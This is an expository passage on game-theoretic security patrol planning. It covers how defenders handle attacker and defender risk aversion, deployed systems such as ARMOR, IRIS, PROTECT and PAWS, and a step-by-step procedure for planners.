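Guarding against each kind of error separately may not be enough when both occur. Suppose each of the attacker's payoffs may be off by 0.1 and his estimate of each coverage by 0.05. In the two-target example, the defender can safely raise the coverage of target 2 to just under 0.56 if there are only payoff errors, and to just under 0.55 if there are only observation errors. A coverage of (0.455, 0.545) is safe against either kind alone. But if both occur and both make target 1 more attractive to the attacker, he strikes there and the defender averages about −5. To be safe against both together, she has to keep the coverage of target 2 below 0.51, which lowers her guaranteed payoff to about 0.02.

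Early robust algorithms each handled one kind of error. In 2014, Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe proposed a unified framework that expresses different kinds of uncertainty, alone or combined, as a single worst-case problem. A survey of robust methods by Mutzari and colleagues lists this framework separately from the work of Qian and colleagues on unknown risk aversion. The framework came a year before BeRRA, and no published algorithm appears to combine the two.

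Combining them looks feasible, at least for errors in execution and observation. For each target, BeRRA's linear test would use the lowest coverage the attacker might see there and the highest he might see elsewhere. The trial coverage determines these numbers, so the test stays linear. The proof that BeRRA can start from the maximin coverage also seems to hold, because more coverage still makes a target less attractive.

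In the two-target example, no risk-averse attacker strikes target 1 if its coverage looks at least as high as target 2's. The defender therefore needs a coverage of 0.5 + α + β on target 1 and can guarantee −4α − 2β, which is 0.2 less than the guarantee against a risk-neutral attacker in every row of the RECON table. With both errors at 0.05, she can guarantee −0.30, still well above the −0.69 of the maximin coverage even before any allowance for late guards.

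Unknown payoffs are harder to combine with unknown attitudes to risk, because the program cannot look up the utility of an unknown payoff. Letting every utility vary within its own range avoids this problem, but it again allows for attackers whom no utility curve could describe.

### A defender who dislikes risk

The defender in RECON attaches no probabilities to the errors and maximises her average payoff under the worst of them. RECON's title describes its strategies as "risk-averse", but she has no attitude to risk in the economist's sense. A defender with a utility curve would attach a probability to each outcome and might accept a lower average payoff for fewer disasters.

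Chicoisne and Ordóñez have studied such a defender since 2016. She faces an attacker who follows quantal response, so she is uncertain both about where he will strike and about whether a guard will be there. They use the entropic measure from the previous section, now applied to the defender. If qᵢ is the probability of an attack on target i, she maximises

−(1/θ) × log(the sum over i of qᵢ × [cᵢ × e^(−θ × d(i, covered)) + (1 − cᵢ) × e^(−θ × d(i, uncovered))])

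With θ = 0.2, the defender would accept a certain loss of about 7.1 to avoid an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 10, which is an average loss of 4.5. The table shows her best coverage in the two-target example when λ = 5.

| Defender's θ | Coverage | Average payoff | Chance of losing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | (0.560, 0.440) | −0.19 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | (0.605, 0.395) | −0.23 | 0.2% |
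| 0.5 | (0.685, 0.315) | −0.37 | 0.03% |

Moderate risk aversion lowers her average payoff by 0.04 and cuts the chance of a disaster by more than two thirds. But these chances depend heavily on λ. If the attacker is as noisy as the paid players in Yang and colleagues' experiments, with λ = 0.76, the chance of losing 10 at (0.605, 0.395) is about 12 per cent. A defender who worries about rare disasters should therefore plan for the lowest plausible λ as well as choose a θ.

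The formula is hard to maximise because the coverages appear inside exponentials. With one attacker, the attack probabilities share a denominator, so the sum inside the logarithm is one total divided by another. The planner can guess a value for this ratio and check whether any coverage does better. This check separates the problem into one term per target. Chicoisne and Ordóñez's 2016 method also uses fewer 0-or-1 variables than the algorithm it builds on.

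*Algorithms for a risk-averse Stackelberg game with multiple adversaries* (2023) extends the model to several attackers, each with their own quantal response. Each attacker's response has a different denominator, so guessing a single value is no longer enough to solve the problem. The paper compares two approximations, MINR, which uses convex programs with whole-number variables, and CELL, which uses only linear pieces. Both also bound how much better the best schedule could be. MINR did better, finding schedules within 2 per cent of the best on average in two hours. The tests used artificial games, so they measure how well the algorithms perform, not how well a cautious schedule works against people.

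*Location and Strategies in Stackelberg Security Games with Risk Aversion* (Chicoisne, Ordóñez and Castro, 2023) offers other ways to express caution. The defender can set an upper limit on the chance of a bad outcome (a chance constraint), which is easier to explain to an airport authority than a value of θ. If she wants the chance of losing 10 to be at most one in a thousand and λ is 5, she needs to cover target 1 about 64 per cent of the time, and her average payoff is −0.28.

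She can also maximise her value-at-risk, the payoff she falls below with at most some fixed probability, but this measure may not reflect rare, large losses. At the coverage (0.56, 0.44), her value-at-risk at the 1 per cent level is −1, because she loses 10 in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, and it would still be −1 if that loss were 1,000. Conditional value-at-risk, the average of her worst 1 per cent of outcomes, is about −8.1 and would fall as the loss grew.

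However the defender measures her own risk aversion, it does not protect her from a mistake about the attacker's attitude to risk. Suppose she believes that he is risk-neutral and never errs. An attack on target 2 gives her either 1 or −1, so whatever her attitude to risk, she wants as much coverage there as possible without driving him to target 1. She chooses (0.4, 0.6), as a risk-neutral defender would. If the attacker is in fact slightly risk-averse, he attacks target 1.

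## Using the models in airports, ports, wildlife parks and computer networks

Security agencies have used Stackelberg games to schedule real patrols since 2007. The earliest systems assumed that the attacker maximised his average payoff. The US Coast Guard's port system allowed for his mistakes, and the main wildlife system used records of past poaching to model his behaviour. There appears to be no published case of a deployed schedule that accounted for the attacker's attitude to risk. The airport and port systems were running years before BeRRA existed. BeRRA also assumes that each guard protects one target, while air marshals and patrol boats protect several on one trip.

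### Airports and flights

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) in August 2007. The software chose which inbound roads would have vehicle checkpoints and which of the eight terminals the dog teams would visit. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, explain that security experts supplied the formulas for the payoffs, which covered passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker could expect. A captured attacker might still gain some publicity, so the game was not necessarily zero-sum. The police could also list several types of attacker and give each a probability, such as 20 per cent for a well-funded terrorist group and 80 per cent for an amateur. In the model, each type maximised its average payoff and broke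 ties in the defender's favour.

Police detected 30 drug offences at checkpoints after adopting ARMOR, compared with four before. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such figures, because the number of checkpoints also varied. Drivers who happen to have drugs in the car also differ greatly from the attacker in the model, who studies the checkpoints before acting.

In simulations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average reward of 1.11, while six teams that chose terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. The simulated attacker behaved exactly as ARMOR assumed, including breaking ties in the defender's favour, so the result doesn't show how the schedule would do against a risk-averse group. Before ARMOR, the police never repeated a checkpoint on two consecutive days, and in another simulation an attacker who looked for simple patterns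 could exploit this. Removing such patterns should help whatever the attacker's attitude to risk.

A risk-aware ARMOR would be fairly easy to build. Each dog team covers one terminal at a time and each checkpoint covers one road, so the coverages add up as BeRRA requires. If there are several types of attacker, the planner could run the linear test on each type's payoffs and assume a target might be chosen if it passes for any type, although this ignores the types' probabilities.

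Publicity is harder to handle, because if a foiled attack attracts more attention at one terminal than at the others, capture is no longer equally bad for the attacker everywhere. The planner would then have to assume a limit on how sharply the attacker's utility curve can bend, or she could end up close to the maximin coverage.

The Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot of a related system, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling), in October 2009. The targets are international flights, and the guards are marshals, who each fly a tour that ends in the city where it began. One test region had 2,571 flights in a week and 2,416 possible tours. Officers gave values to attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers, instead of entering four payoffs for every flight, which would have taken 10,284. The service judged in an internal evaluation that IRIS met its requirements, but kept the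 details secret. In a simulation with real flights and invented payoffs, the defender's payoff in the largest region was 19 per cent lower when marshals chose tours with equal probability than when they followed the IRIS schedule.

The attributes in IRIS come from a standard method of estimating terrorism risk, which combines threat, vulnerability and consequence. If the threat score reflects how attractive experts think a flight is to terrorists, it may already include the terrorists' attitude to risk, and adding a utility curve would count that attitude twice. A risk-aware IRIS would therefore need payoffs that leave out the experts' guesses about what attackers prefer. It would also need a way to handle tours that cover several flights.

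### Ports

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) in the Port of Boston in April 2011. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) models the attacker as a terrorist group that watches the patrols. The targets are critical infrastructure, grouped into nine patrol areas. A boat leaves its base, visits some of the areas and returns within a time limit. In each area the crew carries out one of several activities, and the longer ones are more likely to catch an attacker.

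Risk analysts under contract estimated the payoffs from economic damage, deaths and injuries. As a first step, An and colleagues assumed a zero-sum game, and the Coast Guard proposed to relax that assumption later.

An and colleagues chose quantal response because it had done well in the experiments with paid players. They had no records of attacks from which to estimate λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose a single target. They computed schedules for various values in this range, tested each schedule against attackers from the whole range, and kept λ = 1.5 because its schedule did best on average. This is about twice the 0.76 estimated from online players, whose games had payoffs on a similar scale.

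In simulations, the quantal-response schedule beat one designed for a perfectly rational attacker across the range of λ considered plausible. When the actual coverage could differ from the plan by 0.1 or 0.2, it was better at every λ tested. The schedule for the rational attacker left many targets tied as the worst for the defender, so an error was likely to weaken at least one of them. The quantal-response schedule usually had only one worst target.

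The Coast Guard compared patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT. The old schedules had a busy day and a quiet day each week, and crews visited some valuable targets often on one day and rarely on another. Under PROTECT the quiet day disappeared, and crews visited valuable targets more consistently. The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers, who judged the port from the point of view of a group linked to al-Qaeda. They concluded that the patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT than before. But the mock attackers also advised the boat crews on how to carry out patrols, so the improvement came from both the advice and the software.

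A risk-aware version of PROTECT would first need new payoffs. PROTECT's current game is zero-sum, so the risk-robust schedule is the same as the schedule for a rational attacker, and PROTECT already did better than that schedule in simulations with noisy attackers. To learn whether the attacker's attitude to risk matters, analysts would have to estimate his gains and losses separately from the port's. The mock attackers could help by choosing between gambles or ranking targets at different levels of coverage.

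Taquechel and Lewis (2016), in *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk*, came closer to a risk-aware analysis of ports. They compared publicising a port's security spending with hiding it, both against an attacker who maximises expected utility and against one who follows prospect theory. The best choice depended on how the attacker ranks his options. But the ports and budgets were invented, and the model allocates grants rather than scheduling patrols.

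### Wildlife and fisheries

Poaching, unlike terrorism, leaves plenty of data. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park remove more than a thousand snares a year. At one point only 60 rangers patrolled the park's almost 4,000 square kilometres. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans rangers' patrols, treating each one-kilometre square of a park as a target.

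The first version of PAWS used the weighted-sum form of quantal response, with features such as animal density, slope and patrol effort. It worked only partly in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers had found snares in very few squares, and they could miss some. Later versions combine separate models trained for different levels of patrol effort. The combined model predicts how likely rangers are to find a snare in each square for a given amount of patrolling, and an optimiser plans routes on which they should find the most snares.

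Perrault and colleagues describe two field tests in the same park. In the first, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas that the model had marked as poaching hotspots, and found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of past months. In the second, which covered 27 areas over eight months, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in areas with a high predicted threat as in areas with a low one.

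These are good tests of the predictions, but they don't show whether the patrols reduced poaching or only moved it elsewhere. The optimiser's goal has a similar weakness, because a plan that deterred every poacher would get the lowest possible score, since there would be no snares to find.

PAWS contains no payoffs for the poachers, so a planner has nothing to apply a utility curve to. Its predictions of how poachers respond to patrols already reflect any caution they feel. A curve could still help predict how poachers would respond if rangers patrolled far more than they ever have, because past records give little guidance there.

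Brown, Haskell and Tambe (2014) worked with the Coast Guard on illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico, where the targets are fish stocks. Their method, MIDAS, assumes several types of fishermen and computes a patrol strategy that is robust across them. They tested it in simulations. A planner could add types with different attitudes to risk, but she would need to know what a fisherman would lose if caught. One who could lose his boat may be far more cautious than a poacher who could lose a cheap snare.

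### Computer networks

In a network, the targets are computers and the guards are analysts who monitor a few of them at a time. The defender can also mislead the attacker. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* with a game in which players act as dishonest employees trying to steal data from six computers while two analysts watch. The player sees each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being monitored, then picks a computer. A message may then warn that an analyst is watching it, and the player decides whether to go on or withdraw for zero points.

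The warning always appears if the computer has an analyst, and sometimes appears when it has none. If the coverage is c, the penalty P and the reward R, the chance of a false warning at an unmonitored computer is

(P × c / R) / (1 − c)

One computer in the game had a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and a 0.51 probability of being watched by an analyst. With these values, a warning appeared 65 per cent of the time when no analyst was watching. After a warning, the player wins 8 with probability 0.385 and loses 5 with probability 0.615, for an average of zero. The theory assumes that he then withdraws.

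The scheme therefore depends on a tie, which a player's attitude to risk should break. A risk-averse player takes the certain payoff of zero, which helps the defender here, unlike in the two-target example. A risk-seeking player ignores the warning. If the defender knew that the player had the one-parameter utility curve with a = 0.05, she could raise the share of false warnings at this computer from 65 to almost 90 per cent and still deter him. But a risk-neutral player would then ignore every warning.

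Warnings reduced attacks in the experiment, but by less than the theory predicts for a perfectly rational attacker. Cranford and colleagues reproduced the players' decisions with a model of memory, in which people choose according to what happened in earlier rounds. For example, a player who ignored a false warning and won may do the same next time. The smaller reduction therefore does not show that the players enjoyed risk.

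People also responded to visible defences in an experiment on public places with several layers of security, such as an outer and an inner checkpoint. In *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions*, Kapadia, Unson and colleagues (2025) gave 454 American adults 24 chances to attack. Participants attacked more often when the target was undefended and its average payoff was high, and self-described risk-takers attacked more. Participants attacked targets with a small prize and a good chance of success more often than those with a large prize and a poor chance. Risk aversion would produce this pattern, but so would simply choosing targets where success is likely.

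Network defenders have been slower than airports to adopt game theory. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) suggests that some security professionals distrust any method that works only while the attacker lacks information, and that skilled staff are scarce. The decoy networks that Rahman and colleagues studied in 2026 were still simulations.

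### Where these systems stand

Perrault and colleagues give the status of the four main systems as of January 2020.

| System | Attacker in the model | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Maximises his average payoff, several types | At Los Angeles airport for about ten years |
| IRIS | Maximises his average payoff | Still in use in 2020 |
| PROTECT | Quantal response | In Boston, New York and Houston |
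| PAWS | Learned from patrol records | Becoming part of SMART, a tool used in more than 800 protected areas |

It is uncertain whether the agencies still use the airport and port systems in 2026, and they keep most details confidential. The GUARDS system may never have gone beyond trials. Korzhyk and colleagues wrote that the Transportation Security Administration was testing it for possible use at more than 400 airports, but the 2020 review does not mention GUARDS. Work from 2025 and 2026, such as Sinha's, on risk-averse attackers still relies on simulations.

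There is little evidence that any of these systems stops attacks, mainly because attacks on airports and ports are rare. The best controlled test concerned fare evasion on the Los Angeles metro. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls it the largest field evaluation of security games by length and number of officers.

The first schedules failed because officers could not follow them when a train was late or a passenger fell ill. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared its patrols with the usual ones over 21 days in 2013. The new patrols caught significantly more fare evaders. This is good evidence that the schedules can work in practice, but fare evaders risk a fine, so we can learn little from their behaviour about terrorists' attitudes to risk.

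### Patrols that cover several targets

For each trial payoff, BeRRA adds up the coverages that payoff requires and compares the total with the number of guards. This test is correct only if each guard covers one target.

Suppose the two-target example has a third target with the same payoffs as target 1. One boat can sail a western route past targets 1 and 2 or an eastern route past targets 2 and 3. To guarantee a payoff of r, BeRRA needs coverage of (1 + r)/2 at each target, which keeps every risk-averse attacker at target 2.

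If the planner counts the boat as one guard, BeRRA gives each target a coverage of 1/3 and calculates a guarantee of −0.33. If she counts it as two guards because it passes two targets, BeRRA gives each target a coverage of 2/3 and calculates a guarantee of 0.33. The boat cannot provide the second coverage, because no route includes both target 1 and target 3, so their coverages can add up to at most 1. The table shows that the first result is also wrong.

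| What the boat can do | Best coverage | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Skip either target on its route | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Protect both targets or stay in port | (0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Protect both targets every day | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | −4.5 |

In the first row, the boat picks a route at random and visits target 2 on half its trips. In the second row, target 2's coverage always equals the combined coverage of the other two targets. If the boat sails both routes, target 2 has more coverage than either of the others, and some risk-averse attackers strike one of them instead. If it sails only one, it leaves a dangerous target unprotected. The planner gets her best guarantee by keeping the boat in port, because every attacker then takes the sure prize at target 2 and she loses only 1. If the boat has to sail every day, target 2 always has a guard and the attacker strikes elsewhere.

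When patrols can skip targets, BeRRA needs only a small repair. The coverage it computes for a trial payoff appears to be the lowest possible at every single target as well as in total. This is because the targets that might be attacked need a fixed minimum, which in turn determines how low the others can safely go. The planner can therefore replace the addition with a linear program. If x_r is the probability of sailing route r, she checks whether some probabilities satisfy

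the sum of x_r over the routes that include target i ≥ cᵢ, for every target i

while adding up to at most the number of boats. If so, r is achievable, and the crews skip enough stops to bring each coverage down to the required level.

When patrols cannot skip targets, this repair fails. Protecting target 1 then also protects target 2 and drives the attacker away from it, so the proof behind BeRRA no longer holds. Air marshals have this problem because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. It partly applies to PROTECT's boats, since a boat that only passes through an area still gives it a little protection. A planner can still use the linear test to see which targets a risk-averse attacker might choose under any given mixture of routes, and so search for a good mixture, but with no guarantee of finding the best.

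The size of the games is a further difficulty. ERASER-C, the version of ERASER in ARMOR and IRIS, treats the probabilities of tours as unknowns. It solved the region with 2,571 flights in less than 15 minutes for an attacker who maximises his average payoff. With the tolerances used earlier for 50 targets, BeRRA could need to solve more than 260,000 linear problems for the same region, each with thousands of conditions. Qian and colleagues tested BeRRA on games with at most 50 targets.

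### A procedure for planners

A planner who wants to take risk into account can work through six steps.

1. List the four payoffs for every target on a single scale, in raw terms such as deaths or money. Values for attributes, as in IRIS, save work when there are many targets. A sign of trouble is that officers keep overriding the schedule, because they may know something that the payoffs leave out. The Los Angeles police could change ARMOR's schedules but chose not to.

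2. Test how opposed the players' interests are. Work out e, the largest gap between the attacker's rescaled payoffs and the negatives of the defender's. If it is small compared with the losses she fears, use the maximin coverage unless there is evidence that the attacker makes mistakes. Be suspicious if the gap is exactly zero. Someone has probably filled in the attacker's payoffs by reversing the defender's.

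3. Choose a model of the attacker. Where there are many records, fit quantal response or a learned model to them. For a group with few chances to attack, allow every concave utility curve up to some limit on its bend. The choice has gone wrong if two versions of the model fit the evidence equally well but each one's schedule fails badly against the other's attacker.

4. Compute the schedule, with routes as the unknowns if patrols cover several targets. Then draw 400 sample schedules and count how often each target has a guard. A target with a coverage of 0.5 should have one in 45 to 55 per cent of them, and a much larger gap means that the patrols cannot deliver the computed coverage. Smaller oddities may be chance. A PROTECT user complained that no patrol had started at 4 am or 4 pm in a 60-day test, but 60 random starting times will miss about two of the 24 hours on average.

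5. Stress-test the schedule. Run BeRRA's linear test on it, then change the payoffs, the coverages and λ slightly and see where the attacker goes. If a change of one percentage point multiplies the expected loss, as it does at (0.4, 0.6) in the two-target example, move the coverage away from the tie.

6. Review the schedule after every incident, and first check that the guards were following it. The clearest sign of a wrong model is an attack on a target that no attacker of the assumed kind would choose. Under the even split in the two-target example, this means any attack on target 1. An attack on target 2 is what the model predicts for every attitude to risk, so it gives the planner no reason to change her assumption about his.
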